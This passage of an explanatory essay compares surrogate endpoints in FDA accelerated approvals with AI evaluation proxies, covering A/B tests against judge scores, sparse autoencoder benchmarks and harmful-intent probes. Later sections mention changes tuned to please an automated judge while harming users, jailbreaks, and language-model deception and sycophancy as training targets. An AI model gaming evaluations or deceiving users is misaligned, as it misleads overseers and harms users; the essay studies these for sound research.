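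Covis offered to withdraw Makena voluntarily over 21 weeks, according to Citeline's *End Of An Accelerated Approval Odyssey*. The drug centre refused because a formal order would remove the generic versions at the same time. Commissioner Robert Califf and the chief scientist, Namandjé Bumpus, issued the order in April 2023. Fortune (2023) described it as the first time the agency had forced a drug with accelerated approval off the market. That is right if we exclude bevacizumab, which lost only one of its uses.

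### Pepaxto

The FDA approved Pepaxto (melphalan flufenamide) for people with myeloma who had already had at least four kinds of treatment. The evidence came from a single-arm trial. Of the 97 patients analysed, 23.7 per cent responded, for a median of 4.2 months, and none had a complete response.

The FDA received the first results of the confirmatory trial ten weeks after the approval. Investigators had randomised 495 patients to Pepaxto or pomalidomide, an established myeloma drug, and gave both groups a steroid.

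| | Pepaxto | Pomalidomide | Hazard ratio (95 per cent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median progression-free survival | 6.9 months | 4.9 months | 0.82 (0.66 to 1.01) |
| Median overall survival | 19.7 months | 25.0 months | 1.10 (0.85 to 1.44) |

Patients on Pepaxto went longer before their cancer grew but died sooner, though neither difference was statistically significant. With longer follow-up, the hazard ratio for death was 1.14, and its confidence interval still included 1.

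Oncopeptides, the manufacturer, then revisited 29 patients in the control group whose cancer had apparently grown but without the required confirmation. When it counted them as having progressed, the p-value for progression-free survival fell from 0.064 to 0.032, and the company declared the trial a success. It blamed the survival result on pomalidomide, saying that the drug's effect on survival varied between patients and made the comparison uninterpretable. It also asked to keep its own drug on sale for a narrower group, or while it ran another study.

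Peter Marks, who headed the FDA's centre for biological products, decided the appeal. He treated Oncopeptides' new analyses as ideas for future trials, since the company had devised them after seeing the data. He also had another explanation for the survival result, which was that Pepaxto damages the bone marrow, so patients may have been less able to tolerate the treatments they needed next. This harm would bypass the marker, the kind of failure that Fleming and DeMets thought most important. Marks added that these patients now had several other approved treatments.

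Pepaxto's withdrawal took seven months under the new procedure, but this makes the procedure look somewhat faster than it was, because the advisory committee had already voted in September 2022, ten months before that period began. Measured from the first trial results, the withdrawal took 33 months, compared with about four years for Makena.

The company caused part of that delay by changing its mind. Oncopeptides stopped selling Pepaxto in the United States in October 2021 and asked the FDA to withdraw the approval, then took back the request three months later. Since the drug was no longer on sale, the company earned nothing from a longer appeal. According to the Pink Sheet, Marks credited the new procedure's fixed sequence of steps, which he said let everyone know what had to happen and when. That is plausible, but one case with so little money at stake can't show how the procedure will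 work against a company with a bestselling drug.

### Eteplirsen and its sister drugs

Sarepta's drugs for Duchenne muscular dystrophy have kept their approvals on much weaker evidence. The FDA granted eteplirsen accelerated approval in 2016, although the drug raised dystrophin, the missing muscle protein, far less than senior FDA staff had thought necessary. Sarepta did not produce the confirmatory data on time. In April 2026 Kaltenboeck and colleagues reported that the company was still selling the drug.

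Eteplirsen makes muscle cells skip part of the faulty gene, which lets them produce a shortened form of dystrophin. Sarepta sells other drugs that do the same for different mutations, and the FDA approved those on similarly thin evidence. In November 2025 the company published confirmatory results for two of them. After 96 weeks, patients on the drugs were not significantly better at climbing stairs than patients on placebo. Sarepta said it would still ask the FDA to convert the drugs to full approval.

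A trial in a rare disease can easily miss a small benefit, so these results do not prove that the drugs do nothing. But the original argument for approval was that a little dystrophin would probably help, and nearly ten years after the first approval the company had no trial showing that it did.

### Elevidys

Elevidys, Sarepta's gene therapy for the same disease, costs $3.2 million per patient. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2023 for young children who could still walk. In the confirmatory trial, children who received it gained 2.6 points on a 34-point scale of movement, compared with 1.9 points for those on placebo. The difference was not statistically significant, so the trial missed its primary endpoint.

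The FDA nevertheless converted the approval to a regular one for patients who could walk, and added an accelerated approval for those who couldn't. Treated children had done better on some secondary measures, such as the time they took to stand up, and families said these gains mattered. But the investigators had not designed the trial to draw conclusions from those measures, so the gains could be due to chance.

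Several patients then died of acute liver failure. The FDA, under new leaders, demanded that Sarepta stop shipping the drug instead of proposing withdrawal by the usual route. Parents campaigned to restore access, and the agency let shipments resume for patients who could still walk. Kaltenboeck and colleagues criticise the demand as abrupt, because the formal procedure gives patients time to comment and prepare. The FDA had also earlier converted the approval for patients who could walk, which made that approval harder to withdraw formally because the expedited procedure applies only to accelerated approvals.

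### Ocaliva

In 2016 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Ocaliva (obeticholic acid), a treatment for primary biliary cholangitis, which gradually destroys the bile ducts in the liver. In trial results the agency received in 2024, patients on the drug were no less likely to die or need a liver transplant than patients in the control group. The drug seemed to help when the manufacturer, Intercept, compared its patients with untreated people outside the trial, but this was much weaker evidence because the groups weren't randomised.

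An advisory committee voted that the data did not support regular approval, and the FDA refused to convert the accelerated approval to a regular one. It left the accelerated approval in place while it considered further data, even though some patients on the drug had suffered serious liver injuries. In 2025, nine years after the accelerated approval, the agency found more safety problems, halted clinical trials of the drug and asked Intercept to withdraw it, which Intercept agreed to do.

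Ocaliva illustrates a gap in the rules, because a drug that fails to win full approval does not automatically lose its accelerated approval. Unless the company withdraws the drug voluntarily, the FDA has to start a separate procedure to withdraw the approval. Until it does, the failed trial changes very little for patients already taking the drug.

### Faster withdrawals for cancer drugs

The record for cancer drugs has improved. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that the FDA withdrew six accelerated approvals for cancer between 1999 and 2021, and has withdrawn 25 since. Most of the withdrawals were voluntary. Gilead, for example, gave up the approval of sacituzumab for urinary tract cancers after a trial failed to show longer survival and the company held discussions with the FDA. Project Confirm, which the FDA's cancer centre set up in 2021 to monitor accelerated approvals, probably contributed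 to the increase.

The average time from accelerated approval to withdrawal fell from 9.5 years in 1992–2013 to 3.2 years in 2014–2024. If the study grouped drugs by approval date, the recent average is provisional, like the recent figure for accelerated approvals as a whole, because more of the recently approved drugs may still be withdrawn. That grouping would less easily explain the increase in the number of withdrawals.

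Withdrawal can be quick when nobody contests it, as in the latest case, Zepzelca (lurbinectedin). The drug received accelerated approval in June 2020 for small-cell lung cancer that had grown during or after chemotherapy, because it shrank tumours. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) describes the confirmatory trial, in which 724 people received Zepzelca alone, Zepzelca with another drug, or standard chemotherapy. Median survival was 8.7 months on Zepzelca alone, 10.9 months on the combination and 10.7 months on chemotherapy.

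Jazz Pharmaceuticals announced this result on 12 June 2026 and said in August that it would ask the FDA to withdraw approval for this use. The agency did so on 30 September, less than four months after the June announcement. Zepzelca alone caused serious side effects in 35 per cent of patients, against 64 per cent for chemotherapy, so the company could have argued for keeping it as a milder alternative. But Jazz still has regular sales from a separate approval, for a different stage of the same cancer, and this probably made the loss easier to accept. Although the withdrawal was quick, the approval had lasted more than six years, nearly all of it spent waiting for the trial.

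### What doctors did

After the FDA withdraws approval for one use of a drug, doctors can keep prescribing the drug if it is still approved for another. *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval* (Craven, 2025) describes research by Catherine Hwang and colleagues on four such cases, using the records of 762,752 commercially insured patients. The cases were atezolizumab for breast cancer and for urinary tract cancers, idelalisib for one type of lymphoma and romidepsin for another.

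Use of three of the four drugs had been rising before a negative trial or safety warning. It then fell by 63 prescriptions a month per million patients for idelalisib, 28 for atezolizumab in breast cancer and 344 for romidepsin. Hwang and colleagues concluded that doctors had responded quickly to the failed trials, but insurers may also have stopped paying. The researchers couldn't separate these causes, and few patients took each drug.

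Use did not always fall to zero. Continued use of romidepsin may have been reasonable, because the failed trial mixed several lymphoma subtypes and there was some evidence that the drug worked in a few of them.

The formal withdrawal came between 1 and 47 months after the negative results. In the slowest case, a doctor who relied only on the label would have had outdated information for almost four years. Cancer specialists apparently follow the trials more closely than that. Obstetricians had less reason to stop prescribing Makena, since no other drug was approved for the same purpose. The FDA's briefing for the 2022 hearing still described Makena as the standard of care, three years after the trial had failed.

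### Why failed drugs are hard to remove

A company can profit from an appeal it expects to lose, because it keeps selling the drug in the meantime. In an invented example, a drug earns $10 million a month after costs and an appeal costs $5 million in total. A seven-month appeal is then worth $65 million to the company, and a 30-month appeal is worth $295 million. A shorter procedure resolves contested cases sooner and also gives companies less reason to contest.

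Patients often oppose withdrawal too, and their experience of a drug can be convincing without being good evidence. At the Makena hearing, some women described how they believed the drug had helped them. But in the first trial, 45 per cent of the women on placebo carried their babies to at least 37 weeks, so a woman who took Makena and gave birth on time cannot know whether she would have done so anyway. For parents of boys with Duchenne, who have very few alternatives, even a small chance of benefit may seem worth the risk.

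Sometimes the company's doubts about a failed trial are justified. Covis cited gefitinib, a lung cancer drug that the FDA left on the market after its confirmatory trials failed. Researchers later established that gefitinib works well in patients whose tumours have a particular mutation. The drug centre objected that Makena's case was different, and a mutation that explains how a drug works is much stronger grounds for singling out a subgroup than a search through the data. According to Pink Sheet's *Pazdur On Accelerated Approval*, Richard Pazdur, when he led the FDA's cancer centre, opposed withdrawing drugs automatically after a failed trial but said the agency should explain its reasons better when it leaves one on sale.

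The outcome then depends largely on who has the burden of proof. Several members of the Makena committee said that the two trials left them not knowing whether the drug worked, and the member who abstained noted that nobody could say it was ineffective either. Given that uncertainty, the drug is withdrawn if the company has to show a benefit, but stays on the market if the FDA has to show that there is none. No trial can prove that a drug has no effect at all.

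The FDA could withdraw Pepaxto after a trial of 495 patients because the law required Oncopeptides to verify a benefit, rather than requiring the agency to prove harm. The trial had recorded 225 deaths when investigators estimated that the drug raised the death rate by about 10 per cent. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 3,200 deaths to establish an increase that small with 80 per cent power. If the FDA had needed to prove harm, no trial the company was likely to run would have been large enough.

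## Can the same test be run on evaluations of AI systems?

The trial-level method needs many past experiments that measured both the marker and the outcome. Companies that build products on language models (AI systems that read and write text) often have them. When a company changes its product, it can run an offline evaluation, in which the new version attempts a fixed set of tasks and a second language model, called a judge, grades the answers. It can then run an A/B test, a randomised trial in which some users get the new version and the others keep the old one. The evaluation score is the surrogate, and user behaviour in the A/B test is the outcome.

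A/B tests take time and need many users, so companies would like to skip some of them. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026), a researcher at Spotify, works out when they safely could. He treats each product change as a trial and asks whether the changes that raised the evaluation score most also helped users most.

### Why agreement with humans is not enough

Teams usually check a judge by comparing its grades with people's grades. Schultzberg separates that check from three other claims about an evaluation.

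| Level | Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The judge grades individual answers as people would | Human grades for the same answers |
| Cross-system | The evaluation ranks different models as people would | Human preferences between models |
| Unit | A change affects a user's outcome only through that user's score (Prentice's condition) | Score and outcome for the same user |
| Trial | Changes that raise the score also improve the outcome | Both effects for many past changes |

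Only the trial-level claim helps a company decide whether to release a change without an A/B test. Schultzberg's running example is a customer support chatbot. The judge grades whether each reply resolves the customer's request correctly under company policy. The outcome is whether the problem is solved without a human taking over or the customer coming back within seven days. If a new version writes longer, more complete replies, the judge and human graders may both rightly prefer them, but fewer problems get solved if customers stop reading halfway. Complete response in breast cancer had a similar weakness as a surrogate.

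Prentice's condition doesn't help either. It usually can't be checked, because scores are measured per answer and outcomes per user, and it could be useless even if it held. Schultzberg constructs a case in which every change raises the score by 1 or 2 points and affects users only through the score, but a higher score helps users after half of the changes and hurts them after the other half. The chance of harm is therefore 50 per cent whether the score rises by 1 point or 2. He also constructs a case in which the condition fails but the effect on the score exactly matches the effect on users.

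### Removing the noise

A company has only estimates of both effects, since an evaluation uses a limited number of tasks and an A/B test a limited number of users. Noise in the estimates makes the relationship look weaker than it is. Schultzberg shows that, in a large record, the observed R² is the true one multiplied by two fractions, one for each measurement:

observed R² = (real variance of score effects / observed variance) × (real variance of outcome effects / observed variance) × true R²

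In his example, the real effects on the score have a variance of 4 and the noise adds 1, so the first fraction is 0.8. The real effects on the outcome have a variance of 0.09 and the noise adds 0.09, so the second fraction is 0.5. A true R² of 0.6 therefore appears as 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24, and a team that saw 0.24 might discard a useful evaluation.

To correct this, the team calculates the noise from the standard errors of its experiments and subtracts it from the observed variances. In simulations with 200 past changes, a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as signal, the uncorrected estimate was too low by 0.37 on average, and the corrected one was too high by 0.03. A single corrected estimate still typically missed by about 0.17.

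The correction can also make an evaluation look better than it is. If a team computes the score and the outcome from the same user sessions, their errors will be correlated. With a correlation of 0.3, a true R² of 0.6 came out as 0.86. Companies also tend to run A/B tests only on changes that did well in an earlier evaluation. The results of those tests can vary less than the noise the team subtracts, and in one of Schultzberg's calculations the estimated R² was then 1 when the true value was 0.6.

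Pooling different kinds of change is another risk. If replacing a chatbot's underlying model raises both the score and the outcome more than rewording its instructions does, the pooled data will show a relationship between score and outcome even when there is none within either kind of change. Schultzberg gives an example where the R² is 0 in each group and 0.81 when they are combined. He concludes that teams must define the kinds of change before they look at the data, and estimate the relationship separately for each.

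### Release, drop or test

The rule that Schultzberg derives sets a limit on the risk of releasing a change that doesn't help users, and applies the same limit to dropping one that does. It assumes that the effects on the score and the outcome follow a joint normal distribution. In the chatbot example, the average past change raised the score by 0.5 points and the outcome by 0.05 points. For a new change with an observed gain of x points on the evaluation, the predicted gain in the outcome is

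0.05 + 0.093 (x − 0.5)

with a standard deviation of 0.216. If x is 2.94, the prediction is 0.277, which is 1.28 standard deviations above zero. That leaves a 10 per cent chance that the change does nothing for users or harms them.

At a 10 per cent limit, the company therefore releases any change that gains at least 2.94 points, drops any that loses 3.02 points or more, and runs an A/B test on everything in between. The 2.94-point threshold is a version of the surrogate threshold effect used for cancer drugs, but it also allows for noise in the new measurement. Doubling the evaluation's noise raises this threshold to 5.18 points.

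The strength of the relationship determines how many A/B tests the company saves.

| True R² | Gain needed for release | Released | Dropped | Sent to an A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 points | 2.6 per cent | 0.4 per cent | 97 per cent |
| 0.6 | 2.94 points | 14 per cent | 6 per cent | 80 per cent |
| 0.9 | 1.85 points | 27 per cent | 16 per cent | 57 per cent |

Even with an excellent evaluation, more than half of changes still need an A/B test, because most have small effects whose direction is hard to predict.

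These figures are calculated as if the company knew the true relationship. In practice the company has to estimate it, and a short record can give a poor estimate by chance. When Schultzberg simulated records of 100 past changes and set the limit at 5 per cent, the actual share of bad releases exceeded the limit for 20 per cent of the records. With 400 past changes, this happened for 6 per cent.

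### A judge that misreads the new version

Adding tasks reduces noise, but it doesn't correct for a judge that grades the two versions differently. Suppose the old chatbot gives a good reply to 63 per cent of requests and the new one to 65 per cent. The judge correctly identifies 95 per cent of the bad replies from either version. It also identifies 90 per cent of the old version's good replies, but only 87 per cent of the new version's, because of their style.

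| | Good replies passed | Bad replies passed by mistake | Total pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 0.90 × 63 = 56.70 | 0.05 × 37 = 1.85 | 58.55 per cent |
| New version | 0.87 × 65 = 56.55 | 0.05 × 35 = 1.75 | 58.30 per cent |

A real gain of 2 points appears as a loss of 0.25. If the judge were equally accurate on both versions, the gain would appear as 1.7 points, which is too small but in the right direction.

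The usual check against human graders would probably miss this. The judge agrees with people on about 92 per cent of the old replies and 90 per cent of the new ones, and a team that reported only the overall figure of 91 per cent would have little reason to worry. Language models are known to favour their own writing, so replacing the model behind a product could cause this kind of error.

Schultzberg recommends that people grade samples from both versions, so that the team can estimate the judge's accuracy on each. This can be a lot of work, since detecting a drop in accuracy from 90 to 87 per cent takes about 1,800 good replies from each version by the usual formula. If the team knows only that the judge's accuracy differs by at most 3 points between versions, an apparent loss of 0.25 points could be anything from a real loss of 3.8 points to a real gain of 3.2.

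### What the company stops seeing

A company that follows the rule measures the outcome only for changes in the middle range. It collects no outcome data on the changes it releases directly, even though the rule is supposed to limit their risk. There is a similar gap in the outcome data for drugs that get regular approval based on a surrogate.

Schultzberg simulated what might happen if developers learned to make changes that the judge scores highly. In the simulation, a company considers 150 changes in each period. From the seventh period on, changes that gain more than 2 points on the evaluation make things worse for users. The company keeps releasing about 19 changes per period without a test, and 31 per cent of them either harm users or do not help them, although the rule was supposed to limit that share to 10 per cent. A statistical monitor on the remaining A/B tests detected the problem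 in only 1.7 per cent of the simulated runs.

The remedy is a random audit, in which the company still A/B tests some of the changes the rule would release. When the company audited 40 per cent of them, it detected the problem in 96 per cent of runs, after a median of 3.5 periods. An audit need not delay a release, because the company can give the change to most users and keep a small group on the old version. Schultzberg leaves the best audit rate open.

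### 183 headlines

Schultzberg also tried the method on real data from a public archive of experiments in which the media site Upworthy showed readers different headlines for the same article. He dropped tests from a period when randomisation had failed and tests with too few readers, which left 183 comparisons. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, rated from 0 to 100 how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. The outcome was how often readers clicked.

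Both measurements were fairly precise, so noise can't explain the weak result, a corrected R² of 0.023. The rule required a gain of 134 points for release, but the largest possible gain is 100, so every headline went to an A/B test instead.

This is a useful check that the rule is cautious when the evidence is poor, but we can learn little from it about evaluations of AI systems. It used headlines, and the judge rated them for clarity, although a headline that withholds something may well get more clicks. Schultzberg also pooled ten kinds of headline change, contrary to his own advice, because each kind had only 9 to 27 comparisons.

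The framework is the work of one author and rests on a simple model. In one simulation, a hidden fifth of the changes followed a different relationship. The estimated R² was still about right, but 26 per cent of the released changes were bad, against a limit of 10 per cent. The outcomes are also product metrics, such as clicks and solved requests, which users generate in large numbers. To apply the rule to a safety outcome, a company would need a record of past changes and their measured effects on that outcome.

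### Do gains on evaluations carry over in practice?

A few companies have compared evaluation gains with A/B tests of their own AI products. The most optimistic report, *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026), covers ten successive versions of a chatbot that the bank Nubank released to handle questions about card delivery. Versions that failed the offline evaluation less often also had more satisfied customers. Compared with the first version, the two best had a failure rate 20 to 25 percentage points lower and a satisfaction score 37 points higher.

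Schultzberg cites this work as an early comparison of the right kind, but it is weak evidence for skipping A/B tests. The plot has about ten points, and the team used the evaluation to screen out unpromising versions before customers saw them. Because later versions built on earlier ones, much of the correlation may also come from the product improving in every way at once.

*A/B Agent* (2026), a paper about a system that proposes strategies for companies to test, also reports a positive correlation between a judge's overall scores for the strategies and their online results. The correlation was 0.668, equivalent to an R² of about 0.45.

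Microsoft's results were less encouraging. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a model that suggests edits while a programmer types. The team compared five offline benchmarks with the results of 20 A/B tests, split between two phases of development. None of the reported correlations was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But with at most ten experiments per phase, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant even without that correction, so the team could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

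The Copilot team also found that the software around a model can matter as much as the model. In one A/B test, users dismissed 12 per cent more of the new model's suggestions than of the old system's. After the team changed how the editor displayed and stored suggestions, users dismissed 10 per cent fewer. A benchmark that scores only the model's output would give the same result before and after that change. Both differences in dismissals were only just significant before correction.

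The largest comparison comes from Meta. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, trained a classifier to predict from a reply whether the user would come back within six hours. They combined its score with a few other facts about each version of the assistant, fixed the formula, and tested it on 113 comparisons from eight later experiments, where the outcome was how much people used the assistant over seven days.

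On its own, the classifier's score pointed in the wrong direction in 31 of the 72 cases where it made a firm prediction. The combined formula made 75 firm predictions, of which 58 were right and none pointed the wrong way. (The other 17 were cases where the A/B test found no clear effect.)

Most of the improvement came from knowing whether the new version used a more or less capable model than the old one. All 31 errors occurred in comparisons between models of different capability. Where the two models were equally capable, the formula did only slightly better than the raw score, and the difference could be due to chance. This supports Schultzberg's warning about mixing kinds of change, since the same score had opposite meanings in the two groups. Li and colleagues recommend the formula for choosing which versions to test first, but they still rely on A/B tests to decide what to release.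 A user may also come back within six hours because the first answer didn't help.

One reason gains may not carry over is that people change what they ask when the model changes. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) concludes that a comparison on a fixed set of prompts is therefore not enough to predict an A/B test. It offers a way to estimate from past data when the two should agree, and recommends a live experiment when they may not.

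### Patients and process scores

A medical example shows how much users can matter. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, reanalysed a randomised trial in which members of the public used language models to work out what illness a patient might have. Given complete descriptions written by doctors, the models identified the condition 95 per cent of the time. People using the models identified it 34 per cent of the time, no better than people without them.

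Raman and colleagues divided the gap into steps. Accuracy fell to 83 per cent when patients wrote the descriptions, and to 64 per cent when the information came out over a conversation. A better benchmark could reproduce both conditions. The remaining 30 points depend on what people do with the answers, which no benchmark can measure without data on outcomes. The figures come from a single trial, and the size of each step depends on the order in which the researchers take the steps.

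Even with a gap of 61 points, the benchmark could be a good surrogate for a developer choosing between models if every improvement on it produced a proportionate improvement for patients. The trial gives a reason to doubt that patients would benefit in proportion, since a model that gets better at reading complete descriptions may be no better at helping someone who leaves out the main symptom.

Evaluators also score how an AI agent (a system that carries out a task in many steps) worked, separately from whether it succeeded. In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether such a process score adds anything once the evaluator knows the visible result and the cost. Their agents wrote tests for software bugs. The visible result was whether a test ran and failed on the faulty code, as it should. The outcome, which neither the agents nor the judges could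 see, was whether the test passed once the bug was fixed, passed again when repeated, and still failed after an unrelated change to the code.

Of 1,255 attempts, 722 produced a test that failed on the faulty code, but only 208 of those met the full standard. Four smaller judges added no clear information about which ones did, but a larger judge added 0.05 to the probability that a prediction ranks a random success above a random failure. More than half of that gain disappeared when Yan and colleagues added simple counts to the prediction, such as how often the agent had run its own test.

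The judge's score also became much better at identifying successes when Yan and colleagues told it the visible result, so a process score can look informative because it repeats what the evaluator already knows. But they studied single attempts. To find out whether a change that raises process scores also produces better tests, they would have to compare many such changes, as Schultzberg does.

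## Which proxies in AI safety research have been checked against a later result?

Researchers have checked only a few safety proxies against a result closer to the outcome of interest, and most of these checks were done in settings far from real use. The most thorough checks concern sparse autoencoders, which are tools for interpreting what happens inside a language model. The usual scores for these tools predicted their practical usefulness poorly. Some gains on safety benchmarks have carried over to other safety tests. Researchers have rarely compared test results from before a model's release with its behaviour afterwards, and for most benchmarks they assume that the scores predict that behaviour.

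### Reading a model's activity

A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. People can rarely interpret a single number because it responds to many unrelated things. One popular explanation is that the model stores each concept as a direction (a pattern across the whole list) and uses far more directions than the list has numbers.

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network meant to recover these directions. It learns a large dictionary of "features" and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. If one feature responded to lies and another to requests for weapons, safety researchers could watch for both.

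Nobody has a list of the true concepts to check the dictionary against, so developers train the autoencoder to minimise a quantity they can calculate:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here x is the original activation, x̂ is the reconstruction, and z holds the feature strengths. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Developers of new designs have mostly claimed progress by showing better reconstruction at the same sparsity, so reconstruction serves as a surrogate for their goal of understanding the model better.

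*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case in which the surrogate could fail. An infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one feature at a time and still explain nothing.

In SAEBench, researchers trained more than 200 sparse autoencoders of seven designs and scored them on eight metrics. Some metrics measured how well an autoencoder reconstructed a model's activations, and others measured whether its features matched known concepts or could be used to remove hazardous knowledge from the model. Better reconstruction did not reliably come with better scores on the other metrics. The Matryoshka design, which arranges features in nested levels from general to specific, reconstructed activations less well than the two leading designs but scored best on five of the eight metrics at the usual levels of sparsity. Increasing the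 number of features also improved reconstruction, but in most designs it made the features worse at separating one concept from another.

### Testing the tests

The other SAEBench metrics are also proxies. David Chanin, who had worked on SAEBench, audited six of its evaluations a year later in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026). He scored the same autoencoder repeatedly with different random seeds, tracked scores during training, and built artificial data in which he knew the true features. The last check comes closest to validating a surrogate, because it compares the score with a real outcome.

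Two of the evaluations, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, did badly. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse two concepts, such as a person's profession and gender. The evaluator deletes the features most associated with gender and measures how much of the confusion disappears. In targeted probe perturbation, the evaluator deletes the features most associated with one category and measures whether the damage stays within that category. Both depend on how many features the evaluator deletes.

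| Evaluation | Setting | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation removal | 10 features deleted | 0.65 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 500 features deleted | −0.64 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 10 features deleted | −0.03 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 500 features deleted | 0.60 |
| Sparse probing | 1 feature used | 0.55 |
| Sparse probing | 16 features used | 0.82 |

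The true quality of each of the 35 trained autoencoders is how closely its learned directions match the real ones. When 500 features were deleted, better autoencoders tended to score lower on spurious correlation removal. Even at the standard setting of 10 deletions, an autoencoder that Chanin had built to contain the exact true features scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Sparse probing, which tests whether a few features are enough to recognise a concept, tracked true quality much better.

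Chanin recommends that researchers stop using the two failed evaluations. The Matryoshka design had come first on five metrics, including these two, so the case for it is weaker than it looked in 2025.

Chanin also found that only seven of 34 metrics could reliably tell similar autoencoders apart, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Reconstruction was therefore the easiest quantity to measure precisely, but its practical value was the most in doubt. Heart monitors also counted extra heartbeats precisely, although that count proved a poor surrogate for survival. The audit's artificial data may not resemble a language model's activations, and Chanin used only one small model to test how well the metrics tell autoencoders apart on real activations.

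In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) also used artificial data, training four leading sparse autoencoder designs on activations generated from 3,200 known features, some common and most rare. All four explained about 71 per cent of the variance in the activations, which would normally pass as a good reconstruction. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, almost all of them the most common ones, while the fourth recovered 43 per cent.

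On real activations, where the true features are unknown, they compared fully trained autoencoders with versions that had some components fixed at or held close to random values. These versions were something like a placebo group.

| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability, as graded by a language model | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
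| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

If a placebo improved a marker almost as much as a drug did, the marker would not be good evidence that the drug worked. Similarly, the comparison with partly random autoencoders shows that a high score does not establish that an autoencoder has found the model's concepts. It does not show that trained autoencoders have found nothing, because the partly random ones could still learn a good deal. In one of the three versions, each direction had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point, where 1 means identical, but it could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to that starting point.

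### Against a practical task

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders and wanted to know whether they were useful for anything people cared about for other reasons. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described the results of testing them on detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including requests disguised with jailbreaks (wordings designed to get round a model's refusals).

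The standard tool for this is a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns a weighted sum of the activations from labelled examples. The team expected probes built on a few autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar requests, because they would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. They trained both kinds of probe on about 4,000 examples and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources, including jailbreaks the probes had not seen.

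Given a random harmful request and a random harmless one, the linear probe ranked the harmful one higher more than 99.9 per cent of the time, even on the unfamiliar set. A probe using a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training data. A probe using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar requests, although the team had predicted the opposite. Retraining the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half of that gap.

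One reason was that the autoencoders had lost relevant information. When the team trained a linear probe on the reconstructed activations instead of the originals, its score on the unfamiliar requests fell by about 0.05. A reconstruction can therefore be good overall and still omit information that a safety monitor needs.

The autoencoders did help in one way, by revealing that only the harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. The team removed this and similar clues before the comparison, which also helped the linear probe. Even so, Smith and colleagues concluded that autoencoders were unlikely to transform the field, and moved their basic research to other topics. They advised researchers who kept working on autoencoders to spend much less effort on improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. In effect, they withdrew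 the provisional credit they had given their own method. They stressed that one negative result would not have been enough to justify this, and that other groups had reported similar results.

Their experiment compared autoencoders with a rival method. Testing the proxy itself requires checking whether designs with better reconstruction also do better on practical tasks, much as the trial-level method compares effects across many trials. Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels came closer to this in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, which covers 113 classification tasks, from spotting a front-page headline to judging whether one sentence follows from another. Newer designs had improved reconstruction at a given sparsity, but across eight designs released over about 14 months, any improvement in probing was marginal and not statistically significant. A comparison of only eight designs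 could easily miss a modest relationship.

Kantamneni and Engels also describe how they could easily have reported success. When they pooled information from a whole passage instead of using only its last word, autoencoder probes beat the standard ones on 19.6 per cent of tasks, up from 2.2 per cent. Once they gave the standard probes a comparable pooling method, the share fell to 8.7 per cent. An apparent advantage on noisy data also vanished when they chose the best method by its validation results instead of its test results. Oncopeptides' reanalysis of the Pepaxto trial had a similar weakness, because the company chose the analysis after seeing the outcome.

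A commenter on the post raised a reasonable objection to all of these probing results, arguing that even a perfect autoencoder might do worse than a linear probe on such tests. A task like detecting harmful intent may draw on many small concepts at once, or on concepts that the model represents at a different stage of its processing. A linear probe can combine hundreds of weak clues, but a probe limited to 16 features cannot. On this view, autoencoders should be judged on discovering things nobody was looking for, not on classification. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, accepted that the results matter less to someone who wants autoencoders only for discovery, but said he had hoped for broader uses. The link between reconstruction and recognising known concepts has thus been tested and looks weak, while the link between reconstruction and discovery is largely untested.

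### One safety test against another

Most safety research is about how models behave, and researchers there usually check one benchmark against another. A large recent example is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents tried to improve a language model's behavior through further training. The agents proposed training methods and data, and tried to raise the model's scores on several public safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving its general ability. They worked on ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to jailbreaks.

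Each method was scored by how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score it closed. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, which came out of the company's fellowship programme, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap for deception, while human researchers closed 20 per cent. A model that started at 60 out of 100 would therefore reach 94 with the agents' methods and 68 with the human researchers'. Anthropic attributes the agents' result to repeated testing, so the difference may partly reflect how many attempts the agents could make.

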